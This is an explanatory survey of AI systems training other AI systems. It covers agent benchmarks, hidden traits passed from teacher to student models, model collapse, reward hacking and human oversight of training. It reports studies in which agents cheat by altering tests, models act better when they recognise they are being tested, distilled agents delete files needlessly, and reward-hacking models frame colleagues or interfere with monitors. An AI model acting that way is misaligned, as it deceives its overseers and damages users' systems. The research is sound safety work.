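Even this comparison is rough, because the time limits, chips and test formats also differed. It suggests steady progress, and that nobody had yet matched the makers across all the tests. Results from a competitor's tests also need careful interpretation. When Du and colleagues ran AutoTrainess with Kimi K3, it scored 30.8%, well below Claude Code without AutoTrainess's rules, although Yu and colleagues had found that the rules helped.

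RSI-Master's version of a larger model, with 35 billion weights, scored 41.2% on a programming test, against 37.4% for the makers' version. It scored 4% on HorizonMath, a set of mostly unsolved mathematical problems, where the makers' version scored 0. On the 2026 AIME competition problems, it scored 73.3% against the makers' 83.3%.

The fixed tools also reduced cheating. Du and colleagues measured the share of submitted experiments in which an agent broke the rules, for instance by changing how the test ran.

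| Agent | Cheating without the fixed tools | Cheating with them | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 8.2% | 4.7% | 43.7% | 51.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's agent software | 32.9% | 10.5% | 43.3% | 43.5% |
| *RSI-Master* | — | 0.0% | — | 54.5% |

Restricting the agents therefore did not reduce performance here, and Claude Code improved. But the fall to 10.5% for Codex shows that the tools alone do not rule out cheating. The zero for RSI-Master depends on a list of 12 kinds of violation that its makers drew up, and an agent might break the spirit of the rules in a way the list does not cover. Without the reviewers, RSI-Master's score fell to 44.7%, close to that of ordinary agents.

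### What the companies report about themselves

The agents in these experiments trained models with a few billion weights on small budgets. The largest companies do the same kind of work on a far larger scale and publish little about it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, is the most detailed account so far. One of its three measurements is the share of AI research that AI performs. Anthropic published the account days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development.

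By Anthropic's measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the company used a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with no person involved. Claude "leads" at level 4, meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. More than 90% of the work, including the 26%, was at level 3 or above.

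None of the areas that Anthropic measured had reached level 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at that level would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without anyone's help. At level 4, a person still sets the goal by writing the high-level instruction. In PostTrainBench, people likewise set the goal by specifying a test for each agent.

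The 26% is a share of work, so Claude is not necessarily responsible for 26% of the improvement in the next model. Anthropic derived the figure from internal records, such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI. Another company with different records could get a very different number for the same amount of automation.

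OpenAI described its progress mostly in words rather than numbers. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set a target of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 the company announced that it had built the intern. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's definition of the intern covers well-defined work, so it excludes the hardest part of research, deciding which questions are worth asking. Scribner's *What "RSI" means* (2026) reports a similar account from an OpenAI employee, who said the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models. AI systems run the experiments under human direction and correct much of their own work, according to the employee.

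Outsiders can check little of this. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in May that an Anthropic risk report from February did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. A staff survey that Anthropic cited had too few participants and overly coarse questions, and METR's earlier work had shown that it is hard to get accurate answers from such surveys.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on much closer access to the company, including its internal records. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Even with this access, it is hard to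 tell how much faster AI research has become.

### Is it mostly automated coding?

Critics quoted by Scribner think Anthropic's milestone mainly reflects the automation of programming. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Fortune that developers have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next. He thinks attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems have produced minor gains but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, replied that the companies are now much closer to such leaps, and pointed to the rising share of Anthropic's research that AI does.

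Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025. Sceptics have a good argument that research is unlikely to be going eight times as fast. Suppose that engineers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, such as planning and interpreting results, and that every piece of code still needs its usual share of the other work. If coding became instant, they could do only twice as much of both. Research could go eight times as fast only if coding had taken at least seven eighths of their time.

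Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, made a similar point about bottlenecks in a discussion of Anthropic's figure, though some of his colleagues disagree with his model's assumptions. So either AI has sped up the other work as well, or much of the additional code has not brought matching progress. One participant in that discussion had experienced the second possibility, saying their team could test more product ideas in code than before but found good ones about as often.

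AI has also improved at research tasks that involve more than writing code. Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had practically solved the test. But human researchers had already chosen the questions and designed the experiments.

Researchers could measure the skill of choosing experiments separately by giving a model and human experts the same problem and having one coding agent run everyone's experiments, so that faster programmers would have no advantage. PostTrainBench offers only indirect evidence, because its agents both chose the experiments and programmed them. They could use any training method but almost always chose supervised fine-tuning. RSI-Master's score fell by about ten points without its reviewers, which judged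 results and suggested what to try next. This suggests that poor judgement held the agents back as well as poor programming.

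## Unintended traits that pass from teacher to student, 2025 to 2026

Developers who train a student model on a teacher's text usually remove wrong answers and anything offensive first, and expect the student to learn only from what remains. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that this filtering can fail, because a student can pick up a teacher's trait from text with no visible connection to it, such as lists of numbers. They named the effect subliminal learning. The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

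### Owls in a list of numbers

The main experiment has six steps:

1. The researchers choose one finished assistant model, such as GPT-4.1, as the starting point for both teacher and student.
2. They give the teacher a trait, for example through a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. It might say that the model loves owls.
3. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of random numbers.
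4. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the required format.
5. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the starting model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt.
6. They ask this student, in many different wordings, what its favourite animal is.

The student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, whose teacher had no favourite, named it 12% of the time. The control is needed because fine-tuning on any numbers might change what a model says about animals.

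Researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues harmful or deceptive ends that its developers did not intend. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even when the filter also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In a more realistic test, a teacher that had become misaligned by training on insecure code wrote solutions to mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues trained a student only on correct solutions with harmless reasoning. The student still gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. Live Science used one harmful answer, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, as the headline of its report (Hughes, 2026).

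The trait does not seem to have passed through hints that the filter missed. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to find the trait in the data and read many examples themselves, but neither method found it reliably. The stronger evidence is that numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed the trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. If the lists contained a hidden hint about owls, any capable model should have been able to use it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

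The risk is therefore greatest when the student starts as a close relative of the teacher, as with GLM-5, which learned from earlier versions of itself. DeepSeek's small students, which learned from R1 but started as Qwen models, probably faced less risk.

### Why any output can move the student

Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain this. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a single small enough training step on any output of the teacher, whatever its content, moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it.

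A model with only two weights shows why. Its output is the first weight times the first input number, plus the second weight times the second. The teacher and student start out identical, then the teacher acquires a trait that shifts its weights by (3, −1). The student then trains on the teacher's output for (1, 2), an input unrelated to the trait.

On this input the teacher's output exceeds the student's by 3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 1. Training to shrink the squared gap moves the student's weights by

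student's shift = step size × gap × input

With a step size of 0.1, the student's shift is 0.1 × 1 × (1, 2) = (0.1, 0.2). Multiplying the matching entries of the input and the teacher's shift and adding the products gives 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. This sum is positive, so the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction. Its distance from the teacher has fallen from 3.16 to 3.14.

No input can reverse this. Multiplying by the student's shift in the same way always gives the step size times the square of the gap, which is never negative. At worst the gap is zero, as for the input (1, 3), and the student does not move.

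A student whose weights have moved closer to its teacher's can still behave less like the teacher on some inputs. On the test input (1, 0), both outputs have risen, the teacher's by 3 and the student's by 0.1. On (0, 1), the teacher's output has fallen by 1 while the student's has risen by 0.2. If the trait shows up only on inputs like (0, 1), this step has made the student less like its teacher. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that every trait will pass. It also covers only one small step, and real training takes hundreds or thousands.

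The example also shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the student had started with different weights, and its output on (1, 2) was 3 higher than the teacher's original output. The teacher's new output would then be 2 lower than the student's, so training would move the student's weights along −(1, 2), against the change that gave the teacher its trait.

Cloud and colleagues confirmed the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The student learned to recognise digits even though it was trained without pictures of digits or the teacher's outputs for naming them.

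### What the student learns from the numbers

In a language model, the trait seems to have a simple form. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked at activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the activations in a fairly constant direction. Researchers call this shift a steering vector, because adding it to the activations of a model without the prompt makes the model behave as if it had been given the prompt.

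When Blank and colleagues removed this vector from a teacher while it wrote its numbers, but left the prompt in place, the students acquired almost none of the trait. Adding the vector to a teacher without the prompt passed the trait on to its students. Training had produced a similar vector in the student, and undoing the change in that direction removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

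The vector also helped predict which traits would pass. Of 16 animals tested in Qwen2.5, four (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) had vectors that could not change the model's stated favourite, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. Because different models represent cats in different directions, a vector that explains one model's numbers does little to explain another's. Vectors from a different model, OLMo, made Qwen's numbers harder to predict.

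*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can pass even between models with different starting points when the teacher answers a broad range of ordinary requests instead of listing numbers. The student may simply have learned from faint hints in those answers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports follow-up work in which people and language models could often identify the trait by reading such answers closely.

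### Agents that learned to delete

A favourite animal is harmless, and Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that their traits were simple. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested something closer to a real accident, an agent that deletes things unnecessarily. They used a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion weights as both teacher and student:

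1. They fine-tuned the teacher on 150 tasks in which deleting a file or closing an account was the right thing to do.
2. The teacher wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing files or producing a report.
3. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 word patterns, such as "wipe", "drop" or "clean".
4. The student trained on the remaining plans, of which there were 64, 127 or 245, depending on the run.
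5. The test used 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, for which the student could delete something or choose a milder action such as archiving it.

Dang and colleagues also trained two control students. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks as the deleting teacher, but with every deletion replaced by a reversible action.

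| Model | Destructive first choice, planning only | Destructive first choice, with tools running | Trials that ended with something destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls show that the headline figure of 35.5% overstates the effect. All the teachers wrote short commands, and a student trained on short commands tends to act at once, which sometimes means deleting something. In the version with running tools, the agents could look things up before acting, and the controls chose destructive actions hardly more often than the original model did. The deleting teacher's student still chose them in about a quarter of the trials. This was 20 percentage points more than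 the student of the reversible-action teacher, and that difference is the best estimate of how much of the trait passed.

Results varied widely between runs. In the planning test, three students trained in the same way chose destructive actions in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials. Another teacher had a different bad habit, giving everyone full access to files. On a realistic benchmark of command-line tasks, its student showed it first in 2 of 26 tasks. The original model never did, but Dang and colleagues say they cannot tell this result from noise. A teacher that deleted things only after a trigger phrase did not pass on the behavior.

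Stricter filtering did not help. Another language model checked the plans that passed the keyword filter and removed only one. Students trained on the rest averaged 41.8%. The remaining plans looked, if anything, slightly more cautious than those of the reversible-action teacher. But the student mostly obeyed when a prompt explicitly forbade deletion.

The filter itself may create a signal. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', so the surviving plans covered an unusual mix of tasks. Checking plans one at a time cannot detect that. This is probably not the whole explanation, since traits also passed in larger models, where the filter kept most of the data.

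### Passing a trait without the teacher's text

Subliminal learning can occur without the student copying anything the teacher wrote. In May 2026, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared three kinds of training in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. The student learned from the teacher's finished answers, from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token in those answers, or by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it.

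Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, made each teacher misaligned. The students then trained on harmless material, and a language model filtered out any misaligned answers from the teacher. The table shows how often the students gave coherent but harmful answers to medical and sports questions. The original Llama model did so 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%.

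| Training method | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's finished answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Teacher's probabilities for its own answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The maths column is the better test of subliminal learning. The ordinary questions asked for advice and criticism, so even filtered answers might contain traces of bad judgement. Solutions to equations are much less likely to contain such traces, yet students trained on maths still gave harmful answers about four times as often as the original model.

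On-policy distillation can make a student misaligned without reinforcing the few harmful answers it already writes. When Askin and colleagues removed those answers before each update, the students became just as misaligned. In another test, a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring scored answers written by a model misaligned on sports summaries, and the student's pattern of harmful answers followed the teacher's rather than the other model's. The teacher therefore determined which bad behaviour passed, while the data mainly affected how much of it did. Distillation from an aligned teacher also brought misaligned students back almost to the level of the original model.

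Traits can also pass through an even narrower channel, a single score per answer, as in reinforcement learning with AI feedback. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had students write invented syllables or numbers, while a judging model with a favourite animal rewarded the texts to which it assigned the highest probability. They paired each run with one whose judge had a different favourite. They tried 48 combinations of model, judge, text and animals, and excluded two. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference moved clearly towards its judge's animal. The shifts were small. A typical one made the judge's animal about 7% more likely relative to the alternative, and the students' answers often stayed the same, though judges that favoured rude or harsh answers did change how students answered. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different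 model family.

### Does the effect depend on low-rank training?

Most of these experiments used a cheap form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model stores its weights in large tables. LoRA leaves them unchanged and trains a correction, built by multiplying two much thinner tables:

new weights = original weights + scale × (B × A)

The width of B, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

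In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA, a low-rank shortcut for fine-tuning. They trained students on 10,000 number lists at many ranks. The trait passed most strongly at intermediate ranks (8 for cats, 64 for eagles and wolves) and weakened at lower and higher ranks. It disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

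Nief and colleagues' other main finding is that the trait can depend on the prompt. They trained one student at rank 32 with Qwen's default system prompt, which says that the model is Qwen. Asked for its favourite animal under the same prompt, the student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers. Without a system prompt the figure was 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%. When the researchers switched on the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen", most of the effect returned. The student had apparently learned to prefer wolves when that word was present.

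Feng and colleagues replied in November 2026 that the pattern across ranks arose because Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need larger training steps. Once Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks passed the trait most strongly. A rank 1 student trained on 25,800 lists from a teacher that loved cats named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

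With 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the trait strongly. Repeating the same 10,000 lists 40 times did not have the same effect at the higher ranks. The proposed explanation is that a student with many adjustable weights and little data can memorise the lists one by one. A student with few adjustable weights, or too many lists to memorise, does better with a simple change that accounts for all the lists, such as a shift towards the teacher's preference.

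This settles part of the dispute by showing that LoRA is not necessary for subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that even fully fine-tuned students generated cats more often than the original model. But Feng and colleagues reported each student at whichever learning rate passed the trait most strongly, so their figures show how strongly a trait can pass, not how strongly it would pass in a typical training run. They also kept the default system prompt the same in training and testing, so their results do not contradict Nief and colleagues' finding about prompts.

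The agent experiments suggest that the effect matters in practice, but they do not settle the question. All of Dang and colleagues' students used LoRA, mostly at rank 16, so the results do not show whether the effect occurs with full fine-tuning. The prompt also listed the same tools in training and in the planning test, which may have supplied the shared context that the effect seems to need. But LoRA is common, and a company's agent may well run under the prompt it was trained with. Large companies also train on far more than 10,000 examples, so the absence of the effect in small experiments with full fine-tuning offers little reassurance.

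### Finding a trait that nobody has named

Developers usually don't know which hidden trait to look for, and testing for the teacher's exact trait may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) tested sets of 30 traits of the same kind, such as preferences for 30 colours. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise its student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75.3% of 900 comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own.

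This effect is stronger than it sounds, because each teacher's trait was compared with 29 others and would come first only about 3% of the time if the gains were random. It came first much more often than that, and the gains tended to be in related traits. Looking for a cluster of similar preferences is probably a better test than looking for a single one. All the students in this study shared their teacher's starting model and used LoRA at rank 8.

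Existing defences need to know the trait. Developers can, for instance, include the prompt that causes it in the training examples, or remove its steering vector. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, tried to do without this knowledge. Their method, called STIFLE, assumes that a teacher's trait affects everything it writes in much the same way, whereas the skills in its data differ from task to task. It works as follows:

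1. The teacher writes several datasets on different tasks, such as code and number lists.
2. Each dataset fine-tunes a separate copy of the same starting model, and a program records how the weights changed.
3. The program looks for the direction in which all the copies changed by a similar amount.
4. Researchers exaggerate the change in that direction and read what the model then writes.

Step 3 uses the formula

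trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ × average change

where S measures how much the changes differ between datasets. In a simplified case with two unrelated directions, the formula divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose that four datasets move the student by 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9 in the trait's direction, and by 10, 10, 2 and 2 in the direction of some skill. The averages are 1 and 6, so a plain average would point mostly at the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 16. Dividing gives 100 for the trait and about 0.4 for the skill, and the trait stands out.

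On Qwen2.5, STIFLE recovered animal preferences that were not specified in advance, and models with the preference exaggerated mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the direction it found suppressed the preference and hardly affected the student's performance. But the method returns a direction even when there is no trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. It also misses traits that pass unevenly. Egan and colleagues consider this mostly harmless, because an unreliable trait is less of a threat. Dang and colleagues' results make that doubtful, since one destructive student out of three would be enough to cause damage.

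Other researchers compare a model's activations before and after training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites work in which this comparison revealed the implanted behaviour. Like STIFLE, this method examines the student's internals instead of the data.

### Quality loss over generations

Training on machine-made text carries another risk, even when the teacher has no unintended trait to pass on. If each new model learns from text written by the previous one, the output can become steadily more uniform and less accurate, a problem called model collapse. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, distinguish it from subliminal learning, which can happen in a single round of training and need not make the student worse at anything.

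The simplest cause is sampling. Suppose 1% of the sentences people write use a certain rare expression, and a model reproduces this share perfectly. If the next model learns from 100 of its sentences, the chance that none contains the expression is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A model that has never seen the expression will not write it, so every later generation lacks it too. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain a great many rare things. Models also add their own errors, and developers often set them to favour their most likely words, which removes rare ones faster.

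Fresh human text counteracts the loss. Xie and Hu describe each round's training data as a mixture:

training data = (1 − λ) × human text + λ × text from the latest model

Let λ be the share of machine-made text in each round of training. A rare expression that a model has stopped producing can return when λ is 0.5, because half of the text still comes from people, but it is lost permanently when λ is 1. In theoretical results, a loop with no human text ends in a model that always produces the same output, while a mixture stays stable as long as λ is below a limit that depends on the task. Studies differ on how much machine-made text is safe, and in some, a small share causes damage. Keeping the original human data and adding to it works better than replacing it.

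Besides human text, another remedy is an outside check on the model's output. AlphaGo Zero improved by training only on its own games because the rules of Go determined who had won, and a program that checks mathematical answers can give a language model a similar signal. The danger is greatest for text that nothing outside the model can check.

The evidence so far on whether hidden traits also build up over generations of models is mildly reassuring. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that tracked seven traits over repeated rounds of training, using text that openly expressed them. Each round started again from the original model. The traits usually faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

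## Human oversight of training done by machines

People can check five things: the goal of the training, the tasks, the reward, the teacher model's text and the finished model. Some take much more effort to check than others, and machines now produce much of what people would have to read. A developer who reads the teacher's text can also miss a hidden trait in it.

### The goal and the tasks

The goal is usually the easiest part of training to check, because people write it down. Anthropic publishes its constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a similar document, its Model Spec, so anyone can read them and object to specific sentences.

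A clear goal does not guarantee that the model pursues it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The two organisations trained two models to read and think through a written specification against deception before acting, then counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to its task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

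But the models' reasoning often included remarks that they were probably being tested. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, covert actions rose when the researchers removed these remarks and fell when they added them. Part of the improvement therefore probably occurred because the models recognised the tests. Later training that aimed only at performance also undid some of the improvement.

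Mistakes in the goals set for one model may carry over to later models. OpenAI intends its Model Spec to apply no more than three months ahead, but Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that targets set for today's models will strongly influence far more powerful ones. This could happen through distillation, for example, since new models often learn from text that older models wrote.

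Tasks are much harder to check because there are so many. The Hindustan Times reports that the leading laboratories train on tens of thousands of automatically graded tasks, possibly hundreds of thousands. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says there are too many for anyone to check how easy each one is to cheat on.

People can still check a sample. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, work out how many random checks it takes to find at least one problem in a company's research, and the same arithmetic applies to tasks:

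chance of finding at least one faulty task = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a share f of tasks has a fault and a person checks n tasks at random, the probability of finding at least one fault is 1 − (1 − f)^n. When 5% of tasks have a loophole, 90 checks will find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95^90, or 99%, and take a few days. But 5% of 50,000 tasks is 2,500, and the sample would miss nearly all of them. Reading all 50,000 at ten minutes each would take one person about four years. A large company could afford that, though ten minutes is probably too short to find a loophole in a complicated software test.

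*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) automates part of this oversight by planting a known weakness in each of 89 coding tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent exploits it. This measures how readily a model cheats, but does not reveal loopholes that nobody planted.

### Why checking only the answer rewards cheating

Most of these tasks belong to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, as in the training of DeepSeek's R1. Training then makes everything the model did in a successful attempt more likely. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes a common type of task, in which the agent receives an old version of a public software project and a description of a fault. Hidden tests, which fail on the old version and pass on the corrected one, determine the reward. Passing these tests only approximates fixing the fault, and an attempt that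 passes by cheating receives the same reward as an honest one.

In a simplified example, a model solves a task honestly in 10% of attempts, cheats successfully in 5% and fails in the rest. Each round of training multiplies the probability of both kinds of success by the same factor, so honest solutions stay twice as common as cheats. The overseer sees the score rise from 15% to 100%, at which point a third of the passes are cheats.

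| Kind of task | Honest successes at the start | Cheats at the start | Share of cheats once the model always passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manageable | 10% | 5% | 33% |
| Hard | 1% | 5% | 83% |
| Impossible | 0% | 5% | 100% |

The case in the last row is plausible. The Hindustan Times reported that between 30% and 40% of the tasks in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test that OpenAI used in 2026, were impossible by design. METR concluded that an impossible task leads agents to search widely for ways to cheat the scorer.

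*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that models penalised for the cheats a monitor caught ended up cheating at a high rate in ways it did not catch. The calculation above suggests why. If the monitor catches four fifths of the cheats on a hard task, undetected cheats start at 1%, the same as honest solutions, and make up half of the passes at the end, when the monitor would no longer detect any cheating.

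Stricter automatic checks can also reject valid solutions. *GLM-5.3*, the information page for the Chinese model of that name, reports that the developers removed some anti-cheating checks from their tests for this reason. They had a language model inspect the solutions instead, which is more flexible, but a machine still does the checking.

People can check a model's reasoning and actions as well as its results. The security company Irregular advised this after finding that GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke an explicit rule on the way to correct answers, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular warned that rewarding such answers in training could reinforce rule-breaking. This monitoring takes far more work than running a test, because a person or another model has to go through every step of a long attempt.

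### What models that learned to cheat do elsewhere

Cheating on coding tasks would matter less if it stayed there. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in its own training tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly, because they had neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, therefore rebuilt it with openly available models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems:

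1. They took two sizes of the model Olmo and two of GPT-OSS, a family that OpenAI released for anyone to download.
2. They prepared programming-contest problems with three deliberate loopholes, so that a program could pass the tests without solving the problem.
3. Some models learned about the loopholes from a prompt, which also told them not to use them. Others trained on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts that described the loopholes.
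4. Reinforcement learning gave 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for laying out the reasoning in the right format.
5. The models then took six tests of misbehaviour that had nothing to do with the contest problems.

The table shows some of the worst runs, with the average rate of misbehaviour over the six tests and the results of the two tests that usually contributed most to it.

| Model and size (billions of weights) | Learned of the loopholes from | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Interfering with a monitor |
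|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7, first run | Articles | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7, second run | Articles | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32, first run | Articles | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32, second run | Articles | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |
| Olmo 7 | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32 | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20 | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |

The alarming 65% comes from a single test, and the same model averaged 2.4% on the other five. Repeating the training with a different random seed gave 39% instead of 65%. Golechha and colleagues also trained control models on the same problems with the loopholes closed. The larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more than its control. The smaller Olmo's control also drifted towards misbehaviour, so cheating explains less of the smaller model's result. The GPT-OSS models never learned to cheat from the articles. For most runs, the team tested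 the model as it was just after cheating peaked, so the rates are probably higher than they would be at an arbitrary point in training.

Cheating led to other misconduct in some models but hardly any in others, and nobody yet knows why. A developer cannot assume that a model that games its coding tests is otherwise trustworthy, but the experiment does not show that such a model is generally malicious either.

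Training on the articles alone, before any reinforcement learning, increased misbehaviour in the larger Olmo and the larger GPT-OSS. Unlike in subliminal learning, a person could have seen the danger by reading the articles. But the collection contained at least 75 million tokens, which would take one person nearly two working years to read, and large developers train on far more.

### The finished model

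Tests of a finished model are easy to run, but they only cover situations that somebody thought of. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines models fine-tuned on insecure code, which can make them misbehave well beyond coding. In earlier work, researchers had included a system prompt in this training telling the model to be malicious. The model then behaved much better in standard tests without the prompt, apparently because it had associated the bad behaviour with the prompt. *Conditional misalignment* shows that harmless prompts, such as one asking for a direct and honest assistant, could bring the misbehaviour back. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

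A developer who ran only the standard tests would have approved the model. Such tests could also miss the preference of the wolf-loving student in the previous section, which mostly appeared when the student's prompt contained the word "Qwen". Testing more prompts helps, but there is no complete list of prompts to test.

### When the learner is stronger than the overseer

Every check so far requires someone who can recognise a good answer. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, no person can reliably judge whether it does what the user asked. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by putting a small language model in the place of the human overseer:

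1. The small model trains on correct answers to a task, and the researchers measure its accuracy.
2. It labels new examples, mistakes included, and a much larger model trains on those labels.
3. For comparison, a second copy of the large model trains on correct answers, which gives the best accuracy it can reach.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − overseer) / (ceiling − overseer)

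Suppose the overseer is right 60% of the time and the large model reaches 90% when it trains on correct answers. If the model reaches 75% when it trains on the overseer's labels, it has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or half of the gap. If it copied every mistake the overseer made, it would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

Student models nearly always performed better than the weaker models that oversaw their training. When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two on language tasks. GPT-4 had presumably learned most of the necessary skills in its earlier training, so the labels only had to indicate which task to do. Larger students also copied fewer of the overseer's mistakes than smaller ones. But with enough labels and training, a student should eventually copy its overseer completely,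 including the errors, and large students began copying errors before they had gone through the data once.

Burns and colleagues countered this by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. With the weakest overseer and the strongest student, the typical share of the performance gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method in effect favors the student's answers over its teacher's, which is sensible if the student's are more accurate but would be dangerous if they were deceptive.

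The weakest results came from predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies train assistants. The students usually recovered only about 10% on this task. Burns and colleagues also warn that their set-up may be too easy. GPT-4 had read a great deal of text by people who were good at the tasks, but no text shows a future model how to perform beyond human level. A future model will also be able to predict in detail how people judge things, so it may copy human mistakes more easily.

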